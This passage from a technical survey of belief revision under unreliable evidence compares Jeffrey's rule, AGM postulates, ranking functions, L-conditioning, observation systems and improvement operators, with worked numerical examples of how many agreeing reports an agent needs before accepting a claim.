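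The agent could instead calculate the new probability from the report and then check whether it falls within the bounds. In the four-world example, the odds of A start at 3 to 1, and the bounds correspond to odds of 5 to 1 and 15 to 1. To stay within them, the report must have a likelihood ratio above 5/3 and no higher than 5, which means a reliability above 0.625 and no higher than about 0.833. The tool from the running example has a reliability of 0.8, which is in this range. One report from it raises the probability of A to 0.92 and gives the agent the beliefs that AGM requires.

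A second independent report from the same tool raises the probability of A to 0.98. That is above the upper bound for the original probabilities, and world 1 now has more than half the total probability. The agent already believed A, but the second report also makes it rule out world 2, which violates inclusion. A single report from a tool with a reliability of 0.9 would have had the same effect. Whether the postulates hold therefore depends on whether the strength of the evidence falls in a range that does not depend on the source.

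The best reply is that Delgrande and colleagues are asking a different question, namely what the agent's epistemic state should look like "after it comes to accept" A. They leave open how it came to accept A. Gärdenfors defends the success postulate in the same way, by arguing that an agent with only one weak report would not revise by A at all.

But the reply does not justify choosing the smallest sufficient s. An agent that accepts A after many good reports may have evidence that supports a probability of 0.99. If it uses 0.84 instead to preserve the AGM postulates, it discards much of that evidence and will give up A too easily when contrary reports arrive.

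If the agent already believes a claim, the bounds can make a confirming report lower its confidence. In an example by Flaminio and colleagues, four worlds have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and A is true in the first three. The agent believes A, which has a probability of 0.9. If it revises by A again, s must be above 9/11 (about 0.82) and no higher than 0.9, so the revision can only lower the probability of A or leave it unchanged.

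Flaminio and colleagues propose an operator that avoids this and always gives an answer. If the agent already believes A, nothing changes. Otherwise, the operator takes the midpoint of the lowest range of s for which the smallest stable set stays the same, and that set may be smaller than M. In the three-world case, the range is 0.75 to 1, so the agent gives A a probability of 0.875 and believes that it is in the first world. However, the operator can violate inclusion and superexpansion.

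Their operator is still unsuitable for raw reports. In the running example, the first report of "true" raises the claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.75, and nine more such reports leave it there. A single report of "false" then lowers it to 0.25, and the agent believes the claim is false. If the reports were independent, conditioning on all of them would give the claim a probability above 0.9999.

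### Two other ways to connect Jeffrey's rule with AGM

Two other proposals also treat Jeffrey's rule as a kind of belief revision, but they change what the agent revises by. In 2017, Zhuang, Delgrande and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Probabilistic Belief Revision*, introduced p-revision, in which the input is a sentence about probabilities. Ma, Liu and Benferhat (2015), in *A Belief Revision Framework for Revising Epistemic States with Partial Epistemic States*, use an input that assigns a strength to each cell of a partition, as Jeffrey's rule does. "Satisfying AGM" means something different in each case:

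| Approach | Example of an input | What success requires | AGM postulates that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable sets with Jeffrey's rule | A | The agent believes A | All eight if s is within both bounds, except that the agent ignores contradictions |
| p-revision | "The probability of A is 0.31" | The agent accepts that sentence about A's probability | The first six |
| Partial epistemic states | A has strength 0.31, not A has 0.69 | Each cell has its new strength | All eight, but only for inputs that make A fully believed and scales on which some world always has the top value |

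In p-revision, the belief set contains sentences such as "the probability of A is 0.6" and "B is twice as probable as C". When a new sentence conflicts with the set, the agent drops enough old sentences to restore consistency. Zhuang and colleagues prove that the agent can choose which sentences to drop so that the result matches Jeffrey's rule. In their example, A is true in two worlds with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, and false in two with 0.2 each. The agent learns that A has a probability of 0.3. It keeps the sentences that compare the two worlds where A is true, and those that compare the two where A is false. One of the worlds where A is true must therefore stay twice as probable as the other, so they get 0.1 and 0.2. The worlds where A is false stay equally probable and get 0.35 each.

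The success postulate no longer causes a problem for unreliable reports, because an agent can accept that the claim in the running example has a probability of 0.31 without believing the claim. Inclusion and vacuity restrict revision only when the new information is consistent with the agent's belief set. An agent with exact probabilities accepts a specific number for every claim, so any different number contradicts its belief set and neither postulate restricts the revision. Zhuang and colleagues point out that even conditioning on a claim with a probability of 0.3 counts as resolving a contradiction, since the agent must replace "the probability is 0.3" with "the probability is 1". The two postulates matter only for an agent with incomplete information, such as one that accepts only that the probability is at least 0.2.

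An agent can also satisfy the six postulates without following Jeffrey's rule. Some p-revision functions match imaging, a method by the philosopher David Lewis that moves the probability of each world where A is false to the closest world where A is true. Unlike Jeffrey's rule, imaging need not preserve the proportions among the probabilities of A-worlds.

Ma and colleagues replace the AGM postulates with their own, which also apply to scales other than probability. The revised beliefs must assign a strength to every world and give each cell the strength that the input specifies. The new strength of a claim inside a cell may depend only on its old strength and on the cell's strength before and after. A later input for the same cells, or for a finer division of them, must erase the earlier one. Jeffrey's rule satisfies all of these postulates.

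The last postulate requires the overwriting described earlier, so it is a poor fit for separate pieces of evidence. In one example, someone thinks it 60% likely that a researcher has booked the conference hotel. Information from the laboratory's director lowers this to 30%, and a secretary's memory of the booking then raises it to 90%, as if the director had said nothing. If the 30% and the 90% were independent responses to the original 60%, multiplying the two changes in the odds would give 72%.

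Ma and colleagues recover the AGM postulates only for scales with a property they call Maximality. On such a scale, a claim has the highest possible value if and only if some world where it is true has that value. The agent believes the claims that have this value. Ranking functions (see the next section) have Maximality. A probability function has it only if a single world has probability 1, so the AGM result does not cover an agent that uses probabilities and is unsure which world is actual.

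Even with Maximality, only DP1 and DP2 follow. Ma and colleagues imagine a father who firmly believes that his child is clever and honest, and who would be more surprised to find the child dishonest than not clever. After catching the child in a small lie, he still believes that the child is honest, but much less firmly. He then learns that the child is either honest but not clever, or clever but dishonest. Before the lie he would have concluded that the child was honest, but now he concludes that the child is dishonest. This violates DP3, which assumes that learning a claim never weakens belief in it. Here the input weakened the father's belief, because it was that the child is honest, but less certainly so than he had thought.

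The same choice between keeping an input and weighing it arises for belief functions, which let an agent assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine these functions, treats the pieces of evidence as equals, but the agent can first discount a less reliable source. *Bridging Jeffrey's Rule, AGM Revision and Dempster Conditioning*, by Ma, Liu, Dubois and Prade, develops a revision rule for reliable inputs, which keeps the input and changes the agent's prior beliefs as little as possible. When the input is strongly consistent with those beliefs, the rule gives the same result as Dempster's, much as AGM revision just adds a sentence that is compatible with the agent's beliefs. For a report from a tool with a reliability of 0.8, discounting and combining fits better, because the agent has no reason yet to keep the report's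 content.

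## Ranking functions and models that separate a report from its content

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced ranking functions in the 1980s. They extend a plausibility order by specifying how much more plausible one world is than another, so the agent has degrees of belief as well as accepted beliefs.

### Degrees of disbelief

A ranking function κ gives each possible world a whole number, its rank, which measures how firmly the agent disbelieves that this world is the actual one. At least one world has rank 0, and an impossible world has rank ∞. The rank of a claim is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. The agent believes A if "not A" has a rank above 0, and the rank of "not A" is then the firmness of its belief. If A and "not A" both have rank 0, the agent suspends judgment. The rank of B given A is

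κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

In the earlier circuit example, the levels of the plausibility order can serve as ranks: 0 if both parts work, 1 for each single fault and 2 for both faults. Given that the adder is broken, a broken multiplier has rank 2 − 1 = 1, the same as before, so the agent treats the faults as independent. If the double fault had rank 5 instead, the order of the worlds would be the same, but learning that the adder is broken would raise the rank of a broken multiplier from 1 to 4, and the agent would disbelieve in that second fault much more firmly.

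*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1992) interprets ranks as orders of magnitude of probability. A world of rank n has a probability of roughly εⁿ, for a very small ε. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding ranks, and dividing them to subtracting ranks. Adding probabilities corresponds to taking the lowest rank, because the largest term is far larger than the others. This makes the agent's beliefs consistent and closed under logic, but many small probabilities never add up to a large one. If an agent gives rank 1 to a fault in each of a thousand parts, it also gives rank 1 to "at least one part has a fault", and so believes that all thousand parts work.

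To condition on A, the agent discards the worlds where A is false and subtracts κ(A) from the ranks of the others. The most plausible A-worlds now have rank 0, and the agent believes what is true in all of them, exactly as in AGM revision. In *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples*, Spohn derives all the standard AGM axioms from ranked conditioning and defends them against counterexamples.

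Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision II*, gives the numbers a meaning outside the theory. An agent disbelieves a claim to degree n if n independent, minimally reliable sources would have to assert the claim before the agent stopped disbelieving it. Huber concedes that real sources are usually neither independent nor minimally reliable. He also cites a theorem that an agent's beliefs stay consistent and closed under logic through every update if and only if these degrees form a ranking function and the agent updates by the ranked rules. The theorem supports ranking theory only for those who want consistency and closure, and Shear and Fitelson do not treat them as universal requirements.

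### Spohn's rule and L-conditioning

Conditioning on A gives "not A" rank ∞, so no later evidence can revive it. To keep the belief open to correction, Spohn's rule has the agent accept A to a chosen degree x:

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(A)  if A is true in w

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(not A) + x  if A is false in w

The ranking-theoretic counterpart of Jeffrey's rule gives "not A" a new rank x and keeps every rank conditional on A or on "not A" the same. Huber notes that Weisberg's objection about faulty sensors therefore applies to ranking theory too. For any x above 0, the worlds of rank 0 after the update are the A-worlds that were most plausible before it, so the agent believes what AGM requires, including A itself. The value of x affects only how easily the agent gives up A later. DP1 and DP2 always hold, and DP3 and DP4 hold if x is at least as high as the agent's prior firmness of belief in A.

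In *A Survey of Ranking Theory* (2009), Spohn links x to how the information arrives. A person might learn that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle from a sensationalist newspaper, a serious one, a government announcement, a television documentary or a zoologist's article in *Nature*, or by going there and seeing them. The claim is the same each time, but Spohn finds that he is more certain of it in each case than in the one before.

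Goldszmidt and Pearl's alternative, L-conditioning, is the ranked version of virtual evidence. Its input L is the strength of the evidence, and the rule raises κ(not A) − κ(A) by L, whatever the difference was before. Prakash Shenoy proposed a rule of the same kind in 1991.

In their example, Mary and Bill have been invited to a party, and the host believes that if Mary goes, Bill will stay at home. Seeing Mary very well dressed, the host comes to believe with firmness 3 that she will go. Then someone reports a strong hunch, of strength 3, that Bill will go:

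| | Before the hunch | Spohn's rule, x = 3 | L-conditioning, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Only Mary goes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Only Bill goes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither goes | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| The host believes | Only Mary will go | Only Bill will go | Exactly one will go |

Spohn's rule is right if the informant has already taken into account everything the host knows, including how Mary is dressed. If the informant knows nothing about Mary, L-conditioning is right, and the hunch just cancels the host's existing disbelief that Bill will go. (Goldszmidt and Pearl print 3 as the final rank of Mary's going under the first reading, but their formula gives 2.)

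The host initially disbelieved with firmness 3 that Bill would go, so believing it with firmness 3 takes a shift of 6, twice what the hunch alone supports. A second, independent hunch of the same strength would change the ranks in the right-hand column to those in the middle column. Under Spohn's rule, a second hunch with x = 3 would change nothing.

L-conditioning is also like virtual evidence in that the order of the inputs makes no difference and an equally strong report of "not A" undoes a report of A. Under Spohn's rule the order generally does matter, so an agent that receives several inputs at once has to choose a degree for every combination of the claims. Goldszmidt and Pearl call this hopeless when there are many observations.

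L-conditioning violates the success postulate, which is appropriate when the report comes from an unreliable tool. The host hears that Bill will go but does not come to believe it, because the evidence is no stronger than the host's earlier disbelief.

### Constraints and unreliable messages

Dubois and Prade (1996), in *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting*, distinguish two meanings of an input such as "A, with certainty α". It can be a constraint, so that A must have certainty α afterwards, as in Jeffrey's rule and Spohn's. Or it can be an unreliable message, so that α measures how far the agent trusts that it has learned A, and otherwise it has learned nothing. In terms of probability, the second reading gives any claim B the new probability

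α × P(B | A) + (1 − α) × P(B)

Jeffrey's rule has P(B | not A) where this formula has its final P(B). When α is 0, this formula leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, as a worthless message should, whereas Jeffrey's rule makes the agent certain of "not A".

The message reading seems to suit a noisy tool, but α is easy to get wrong because, like a Jeffrey input, it must already take the prior into account. Suppose the tool in the running example works 60% of the time and otherwise reports "true" or "false" at random. Its reliability is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, as before. The agent's prior for the claim is 0.1, so the tool works and reports "true" with probability 0.06, and it reports "true" with a total probability of 0.26. After a report of "true", the probability that the tool was working is about 0.06 / 0.26 = 0.23. With this as α, the formula gives the claim a probability of 0.31, which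 agrees with Bayes' theorem. Setting α to 0.6, the prior probability that the tool works, gives 0.64, and setting it to the reliability of 0.8 gives 0.82.

Dubois and Prade work mainly in possibility theory, where each world has a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, and at least one world has degree 1. A claim is as possible as the most possible world in which it is true, and its certainty is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. A rank of n translates to a possibility of 2⁻ⁿ.

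In this setting, the two readings differ most when the agent already believes A with a certainty above α. The constraint reading lowers the certainty to α, while the message reading never lowers it. But even under the message reading, one weak message can overturn a firm disbelief in A. The rule always gives the best A-worlds possibility 1, so the agent comes to believe A for any α above 0.

In *A general framework for revising belief bases using qualitative Jeffrey’s rule*, Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues use the constraint reading to bring many methods of revision under one rule. As in Jeffrey's rule, the input gives a new value to each cell of a partition. The product version of the rule rescales all the worlds in a cell by the same factor. The minimum version uses only the order of the values and changes fewer of them, but it can make worlds tie that were previously distinct. Only the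 product version is the unique rule that preserves conditional values, as rigidity requires. With two cells, A and "not A", and a possibility of 1 for A, the rule reproduces these methods:

| Method | Version of the rule | Possibility given to "not A" |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on A | Either | 0 |
| Adjustment, Mary-Anne Williams's method for accepting A to a chosen degree | Minimum | Any chosen value between 0 and 1 |
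| Natural revision, if the agent does not already believe A | Minimum | Just below 1 and above all other values below 1 |
| Lexicographic revision | Product | Lower than the value of the least plausible A-world |

With more cells, an agent can revise by a whole plausibility order, so that the new order takes priority and the old one breaks ties. Benferhat and colleagues also recover a reinforcement operator, which makes A one step more plausible without necessarily making the agent believe it. This is an improvement operator of the kind discussed in the next section. To reproduce it, the agent must calculate the input from A's current possibility.

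### Conditioning on having observed A

All these rules need a number for the strength of the evidence or of the resulting belief, but none specifies where that number comes from. *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* (Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, 1998) derives it from a model of the source. The paper also uses ranks, but its agent conditions on having observed A rather than on A itself.

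Their model, called an observation system, takes runs as its basic possibilities. Each run combines a world that never changes with an endless sequence of observations. The agent starts with a ranking of all the runs, which expresses both its initial beliefs and its view of how the source behaves in each world. It remembers every observation, and after each one it rules out the runs whose observations so far differ from its own. It then believes whatever is true of the world in all the most plausible runs that remain.

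In their main example, an agent sends one person three questionnaires that ask for the person's salary in tens of thousands of dollars. The agent initially believes that the salary is 3, 4 or 5, and finds these equally plausible. It expects people to exaggerate, and ranks the possible patterns of answers for someone with a salary of s:

| Pattern | Three answers | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental exaggeration | s + 1, s + 2, s + 3 | 0 |
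| Consistent exaggeration | s + 2, s + 2, s + 2 | 0 |
| Reluctant exaggeration | s, s + 1, s + 1 | 1 |
| No exaggeration | s, s, s | 2 |
| Any other pattern | | 3 |

The first answer is 6. This fits an incremental exaggerator who earns 5 or a consistent one who earns 4, so the agent believes that the salary is 4 or 5. The second answer is 7, which leaves only the incremental exaggerator among the most plausible runs. The agent now believes that the salary is 5, a figure the person never gave. The third answer is 7 again, but an incremental exaggerator would have said 8. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that the agent now believes that the person is a reluctant exaggerator with a salary of 6.

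The printed ranks do not quite support this last step. Every run with a salary other than 3, 4 or 5 has rank 3, and after the third answer all the salaries tie at 3. The conclusion would follow if, for example, "any other pattern" had rank 5 and an unexpected salary added 3 to the rank of its pattern. A reluctant exaggerator who earns 6 would then have rank 4, and every alternative would have rank 5 or more.

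Observation systems can represent almost any coherent policy for using reports. Boutilier and colleagues prove that these systems generate exactly the revision functions that meet one condition, O1. O1 requires that at every stage some possible next observations be unsurprising, and that the agent's current beliefs be exactly those it would hold no matter which of them came next. O1 resembles the earlier requirement that a prior equal the weighted average of the probabilities the agent might end up with.

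### The Markov assumption

Ranking every possible sequence of observations in every world is rarely practical. The Markov assumption makes it much easier. It states that the plausibility of an observation depends only on the world, and not on earlier observations or the time. The agent then needs just a rank for each world and a rank for each observation given each world. When a report arrives, it updates the rank of each world w by

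κ′(w) = κ(w) + κ(report | w) − m

where m is the lowest value of κ(w) + κ(report | w) for any world. This is Bayes' theorem in ranks. L-conditioning is the special case in which a report of A has one rank in all the A-worlds and a rank higher by L in all the others. The general rule also allows a report to support some A-worlds more than others.

The questionnaire patterns violate the assumption, because someone who has just answered 6 is more likely to answer 7 next if they exaggerate incrementally. In a second version of the survey, each answer is separate. An answer of s + 2 has rank 0, s + 1 has rank 1, s has rank 2 and anything else has rank 3. If the agent gives an initial rank of 3 to salaries other than 3, 4 and 5, the two versions compare as follows:

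| Answers so far | Belief with patterns (adjusted ranks) | Belief with separate answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4 or 5 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| 6 | 4 or 5 | 4 |
| 6, 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 6, 7, 7 | 6 | 5 |

With separate answers, the order of the answers doesn't affect the final belief, so the recency objection to AGM doesn't arise. Boutilier and colleagues call this order independence O2. O1 and O2 are necessary but not sufficient for a Markov model, and the authors left open which further conditions would suffice.

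*Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) treats fallible observations more simply. The agent orders them by reliability and, when they cannot all be correct, discards some to restore consistency. The order comes from outside the theory and may just favor recent observations. The agent uses each observation in full or not at all, whereas in an observation system even a report that the agent does not believe can change the ranks and make its claim easier to accept later.

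### Informative and credible sources

Nothing so far requires reports to be accurate. In an observation system where the source reports A only when A is false, an agent who receives a report of A will believe "not A". Boutilier and colleagues therefore look for a condition under which a report of A supports A.

They first consider *informative* sources. A source is informative if, in each world, it is more likely to report any given truth than any given falsehood. This sounds sufficient, but it is not. In their example there are two worlds, one where A is true and one where it is false, and the source usually reports nothing of interest:

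| Observation | Rank if A is true | Rank if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of interest | 0 | 0 |
| Report of A | 3 | 2 |
| Report of "not A" | 4 | 1 |

The source is informative because 3 is less than 4 and 1 is less than 2. But a report of A is less surprising if A is false. If the agent starts with no opinion, then after k reports of A, the world where A is true has a total of 3k and the other has 2k. The agent therefore believes "not A" with firmness k, and each further report of A strengthens that belief.

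Boutilier and colleagues imagine a salary survey in which people who earn $100,000 or more rarely answer the question. People who earn $90,000 usually report their true salary if they answer, but they still claim $100,000 more often than people who earn that much do. The agent is then right to treat an answer of "$100,000" as evidence of a lower salary.

The same thing can happen with ordinary probabilities. Suppose that 3% of high earners report a high salary, 1% report a low one and the rest do not answer. Among low earners, 10% report a high salary and 30% a low one. Both groups usually tell the truth when they answer. Yet a report of a high salary has a likelihood ratio of 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3, so it lowers the probability of a high salary from 0.5 to about 0.23. This cannot happen with a tool that always reports "true" or "false" and has the same reliability, above one half, whether the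 claim is true or false. If a source can stay silent, the agent needs to know how often the source does so when the claim is true and when it is false.

A *credible* source meets a condition that compares worlds instead of reports. For every claim A, a report of A must be more plausible in each world where A is true than in any world where A is false. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a credible source in a Markov model secures two weaker versions of success:

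- O3: If the agent does not disbelieve A, one report of A makes it believe A.
- O4: If some further sequence of observations could stop the agent disbelieving A, enough reports of A in a row will make it believe A.

O3 holds because an agent that does not disbelieve A gives rank 0 to some A-world, and the report adds less to that world's rank than to the rank of any world where A is false. O4 holds because ranks are whole numbers, so each report lowers the ranks of the A-worlds by at least one relative to the others.

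Credibility is a demanding condition. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds most readily for open flames (rank 0), then for burnt toast (rank 1), and then for a smoldering fire (rank 2). The alarm is not credible about fires, because toast sets it off more easily than a smoldering fire does. If the agent initially gives toast and a smoldering fire rank 0 and open flames rank 5, one alarm makes it believe that the cause is toast, which violates O3. But after six alarms it believes that there are open flames, so repeated reports from a source that is not credible can still convince an agent.

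O3 also gives too much weight to weak evidence. In the running example, the agent suspends judgment on a claim with a probability of 0.1 and still does so after one report. In ranking theory as described so far, an agent that suspends judgment gives both the claim and its negation rank 0, so even the smallest shift produces a belief. Spohn mentions widening the neutral range as a remedy. The agent picks a number z and believes A only if "not A" has a rank above z. Its beliefs remain consistent and closed under logic. If z is 1 and each report shifts the ranks by 1, an agent that starts with both at 0 needs two reports to believe A. O3 then fails, but O4 still holds.

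### What it takes to recover AGM

Boutilier and colleagues treat each report as the result of a test that yields either A or "not A". An informative source is credible if it also satisfies experiment-independence, which requires the test of A to be equally plausible in every world. The survey violates this requirement because people with high salaries are less likely to answer at all. Boutilier and colleagues themselves say that the assumption does not seem very natural.

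Even a credible source does not restore the success postulate, because an agent that firmly disbelieves A may need several reports before it believes A. Success requires the agent to know that the source is accurate, meaning that it cannot report A in any world where A is false. One report of A then rules out all such worlds.

Even accurate reports do not guarantee that all the AGM postulates hold. In the earlier three prisoners puzzle, suppose the truthful jailer avoids naming c whenever he can. If he names c, prisoner a concludes that b will survive. This does not follow from "c will die" and a's old beliefs, which left open whether a or b would survive. The success postulate holds, but the inclusion postulate fails because the jailer's choice of what to report also gives a information.

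To recover all the AGM postulates, Boutilier and colleagues add a strong form of experiment-independence, in which every test has rank 0 in every world. If the source is also accurate, a report of A has rank 0 wherever A is true and rank ∞ wherever it is false. Conditioning on having observed A is then the same as conditioning on A. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, Friedman and Halpern likewise find that AGM revision assumes that the agent learns from an observation only that its content is true. They call their formal version of this assumption "quite a strong" one.

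## How many agreeing reports it takes to accept a claim

Under condition O4, an agent that receives enough consecutive reports of a claim will believe it, but the condition does not specify how many are enough. An agent that assigns probabilities can calculate the number if it knows the source's reliability and the reports are independent given whether the claim is true.

### The count for agreeing reports

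Write o for the prior odds of the claim, r for the likelihood ratio of a report, and t for the acceptance threshold expressed as odds, c / (1 − c). Each agreeing report multiplies the odds by r, so after n of them the odds are o × rⁿ. The agent accepts the claim when this reaches t, which takes the smallest whole number n such that

n ≥ log(t / o) / log(r)

In the running example, o is 1/9, t is 19 and r is 4, so the reports have to multiply the odds by 171. Three reports multiply them by 64 and four by 256, so the agent accepts the claim after the fourth report. The claim's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.31, 0.64, 0.88 and then 0.97.

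The next table gives the number of agreeing reports for other priors and reliabilities, with the threshold still at 0.95:

| Prior probability | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The prior has a modest effect on the number of reports needed. At a reliability of 0.8, a claim with a prior of 0.001 needs only four more reports than one with a prior of 0.1. Lowering the reliability from 0.8 to 0.6 adds many more, because the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. Raising the threshold adds fairly few. In the running example, five reports are enough for a threshold of 0.99 and seven for 0.999. If the tool wrongly passed only 5% of false claims, its likelihood ratio would be 16, and two reports would be enough for the example's original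 threshold.

The formula applies to the plain threshold rule. Delgrande's rule, which collects worlds starting with the most probable, can require more reports when the claim covers many possibilities. Suppose a file is either deleted, with probability 0.9, or in one of 100 equally likely folders. After the tool reports four times that the file still exists, the probability that it does is 0.97. But "deleted" is still the most probable single world, at 0.034 compared with just under 0.01 for each folder, so the agent cannot rule it out and accepts that the file exists only after a fifth report.

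An agent may also accept that at least one of two claims is true before accepting either. In an example by Delgrande, the threshold is 0.9, the reliability is 0.8, and claims a and b start at 0.5 and 0.6. One report of a raises the probability of a to 0.8, and the agent accepts only "a or b". A second report of a raises it to 0.94, and the agent accepts a. If the second report is of b instead, a and b have probabilities of 0.78 and 0.86, and the agent still accepts only "a or b".

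Agents that use the tool's reports in other ways behave very differently:

| Reports of "true" | Likelihood ratio of 4 each time | Jeffrey input of 0.8 each time | AGM revision by the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31, suspends judgment | 0.80, suspends judgment | Believes |
| 2 | 0.64, suspends judgment | 0.80, suspends judgment | Believes |
| 3 | 0.88, suspends judgment | 0.80, suspends judgment | Believes |
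| 4 | 0.97, accepts | 0.80, suspends judgment | Believes |
| 100 | Above 0.9999, accepts | 0.80, suspends judgment | Believes |

With a fixed Jeffrey input of 0.95 or more, the agent accepts the claim after one report, and with any lower input it never does. No fixed input therefore makes the agent wait for the fourth report.

### Streams of mixed reports

A tool that makes mistakes will eventually contradict itself. If it is equally reliable on true and false claims, each "false" report cancels one "true" report, so the odds depend only on the lead, the number of "true" reports minus the number of "false" ones. Ten "true" reports and six "false" ones have the same effect as four "true" reports alone. The agent in the running example accepts the claim whenever the lead is at least four.

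If the claim is true, each report raises the lead by one with probability 0.8 and lowers it by one with probability 0.2, so the lead follows a random walk. Let m be the average number of reports needed to raise the lead by one. If the next report lowers the lead, it then has to rise by two, which takes another 2m reports on average. So m = 1 + 0.2 × 2m, which gives m = 5/3, and a lead of four takes 4 × 5/3, or about 6.7, reports on average. The lead eventually reaches four with probability 1. It does so in the first four reports 41% of the time and within ten 90% of the time.

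If the claim is false, the lead tends to fall and may never reach four. Let s be the probability that it ever rises one step above its present level. The next report raises the lead with probability 0.2 and lowers it with probability 0.8, in which case it must later climb two steps, so s = 0.2 + 0.8 × s². The solutions are 1/4 and 1, and 1/4 is correct here because the lead tends to fall. The probability of climbing four steps is therefore (1/4)⁴ = 1/256.

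Notes from Columbia University apply the same formula to an insurance company that gains or loses one unit of money each day. If the company starts with i units in reserve and gains with probability p above one half, it eventually goes bankrupt with probability ((1 − p) / p)ⁱ. If p is one half or less, it is certain to go bankrupt.

Out of 1,000 claims with a prior of 0.1, the agent eventually accepts all 100 true ones and about 3.5 of the 900 false ones. About 3.4% of the claims it accepts are therefore false, which matches the probability of 0.966 it gives a claim at a lead of four. So the agent can keep collecting reports until it reaches the threshold without becoming overconfident.

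When the agent stops collecting reports matters more. The claim starts with a 0.9 probability of being false, so a first report of "false" raises that to 0.97, and the agent accepts that the claim is false. If it stopped collecting reports as soon as it accepted either answer, it would reject about a quarter of the true claims and accept one in 341 false claims. Because true claims are rare, 2.7% of the claims it rejected would be true, which is within the error that its threshold allows. An agent that must avoid missing true claims should keep collecting reports or use a stricter threshold for rejection.

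All these figures assume that the agent uses the right value of q. Suppose the agent thinks the tool's reliability is 0.8 when it is really 0.6. A false claim then reaches a lead of four with probability (0.4 / 0.6)⁴, or about 1/5. Out of the same 1,000 claims, the agent would accept 100 true ones and about 178 false ones, giving each a probability of 0.97 when accepting it. Because the tool's reliability is only 0.6, the agent should have waited for a lead of 13.

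### Repetition, truth and lasting belief

Three statements about repeated reports are easy to confuse:

- If an agent receives the same report often enough, it comes to believe it.
- If a claim is true, the agent eventually believes it.
- Once the agent believes a claim, it goes on believing it.

Under Delgrande's theorem, an agent accepts A after enough reports of A in a row if A starts with a probability above zero. Each report multiplies the odds of A by the same factor above 1, so the probability of A approaches 1. Eventually every A-world that started with a nonzero probability is more probable than any world where A is false, and the total probability of the A-worlds reaches the threshold.

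The theorem needs the proviso because an agent that gives A zero probability keeps the same beliefs however often it receives the report. The threshold must also be below 1. Delgrande's definition allows a threshold of exactly 1, but then no number of fallible reports could rule out the worlds where A is false.

The theorem does not require A to be true. If the tool happened to report "true" four times about a false claim, the agent would accept it. Whether the agent eventually believes a true claim depends on the source as well as on the agent's rule. In the random walk, the agent reaches the threshold for every true claim because the tool is right more often than wrong. If the tool reported at random, the lead would drift up and down regardless of whether the claim was true.

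After the agent first accepts a true claim, the next report is "false" with probability 0.2, which lowers the claim's probability to 0.88 and makes the agent suspend judgment. In a quarter of cases, the lead falls below four at some point after acceptance. Because the lead rises by 0.6 per report on average, the agent gives up a true claim only finitely many times and then believes it for good, but it can never tell whether it has reached that stage. When a false claim reaches a lead of four, the agent gives it up after 5/3 more reports on average, but it keeps the error if it stops listening once it has accepted the claim.

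### Improvement operators

Ranking functions and plausibility orders also allow belief to build up gradually. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2008), in *Improvement Operators*, replace the success postulate with a weaker requirement. Let Ψ be the agent's epistemic state, and let Ψ ∘ⁿ A be the state after it has taken in A n times. Postulate I1 is:

For some n, A ∈ Bel(Ψ ∘ⁿ A)

Konieczny, Medina Grespan and Pino Pérez point out in *Taxonomy of Improvement Operators and the Problem of Minimal Change* that the success postulate is the special case where n is always 1. The other basic postulates treat all the repetitions, up to the one after which the agent first believes the claim, as a single revision that must satisfy the AGM postulates. For example, if A is compatible with the agent's beliefs, the agent must end up with its old beliefs, A, and what follows from them together.

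Delgrande's agent satisfies I1 for every claim it considers possible, but it does not use an improvement operator. In his counterexample to vacuity, the agent never comes to believe both A and B, however many reports of B it receives, whereas an improvement operator would have to produce both beliefs.

The simplest improvement operator on ranks adds 1 to the rank of every world where A is false. It then subtracts the same number from all the ranks, if necessary, so that the lowest is 0 again. This is L-conditioning with a strength of 1. Suppose someone has lost a key and thinks it is in a coat, or less plausibly in a bag, on a desk or in a car. A friend who keeps finding new clues reports each time that the key is in the car:

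| Reports of "car" | Coat | Bag | Desk | Car | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Coat |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Coat |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Coat |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Coat or car |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Car |

A claim at rank 3 needs three reports to tie with the best alternative and a fourth to overtake it. In general, a claim at rank k needs k + 1 reports. If the operator adds x instead of 1, the number of reports must be greater than k / x. When x is 1, a single report can never take the agent from disbelieving a claim to believing it. Konieczny and colleagues call operators with this property soft. When x is 2, a single report can do this if the claim starts at rank 1.

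An agent that stores only an order can need a different number of reports. Konieczny and Pino Pérez's original operator moves the A-worlds by one occupied level of the order at a time. In the table every rank up to 3 is occupied, so the number is the same. But if the coat and the car were the only possibilities, they would be on neighboring levels, and two reports would be enough whatever the initial ranks. Further reports also stop changing the order once every A-world is ahead of all the others, whereas reports can keep adding to ranks without limit.

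Ranks can approximate the running example. Prior odds of 1 to 9 count against the claim as much as about 1.6 reports of "false", so the agent could start the claim at rank 2. It would then believe the claim after three reports, when the probability is 0.88. If it used Spohn's wider neutral range, with z = 1, it would wait for the fourth report, as the agent with a threshold of 0.95 does.

### Finding the truth from noisy reports

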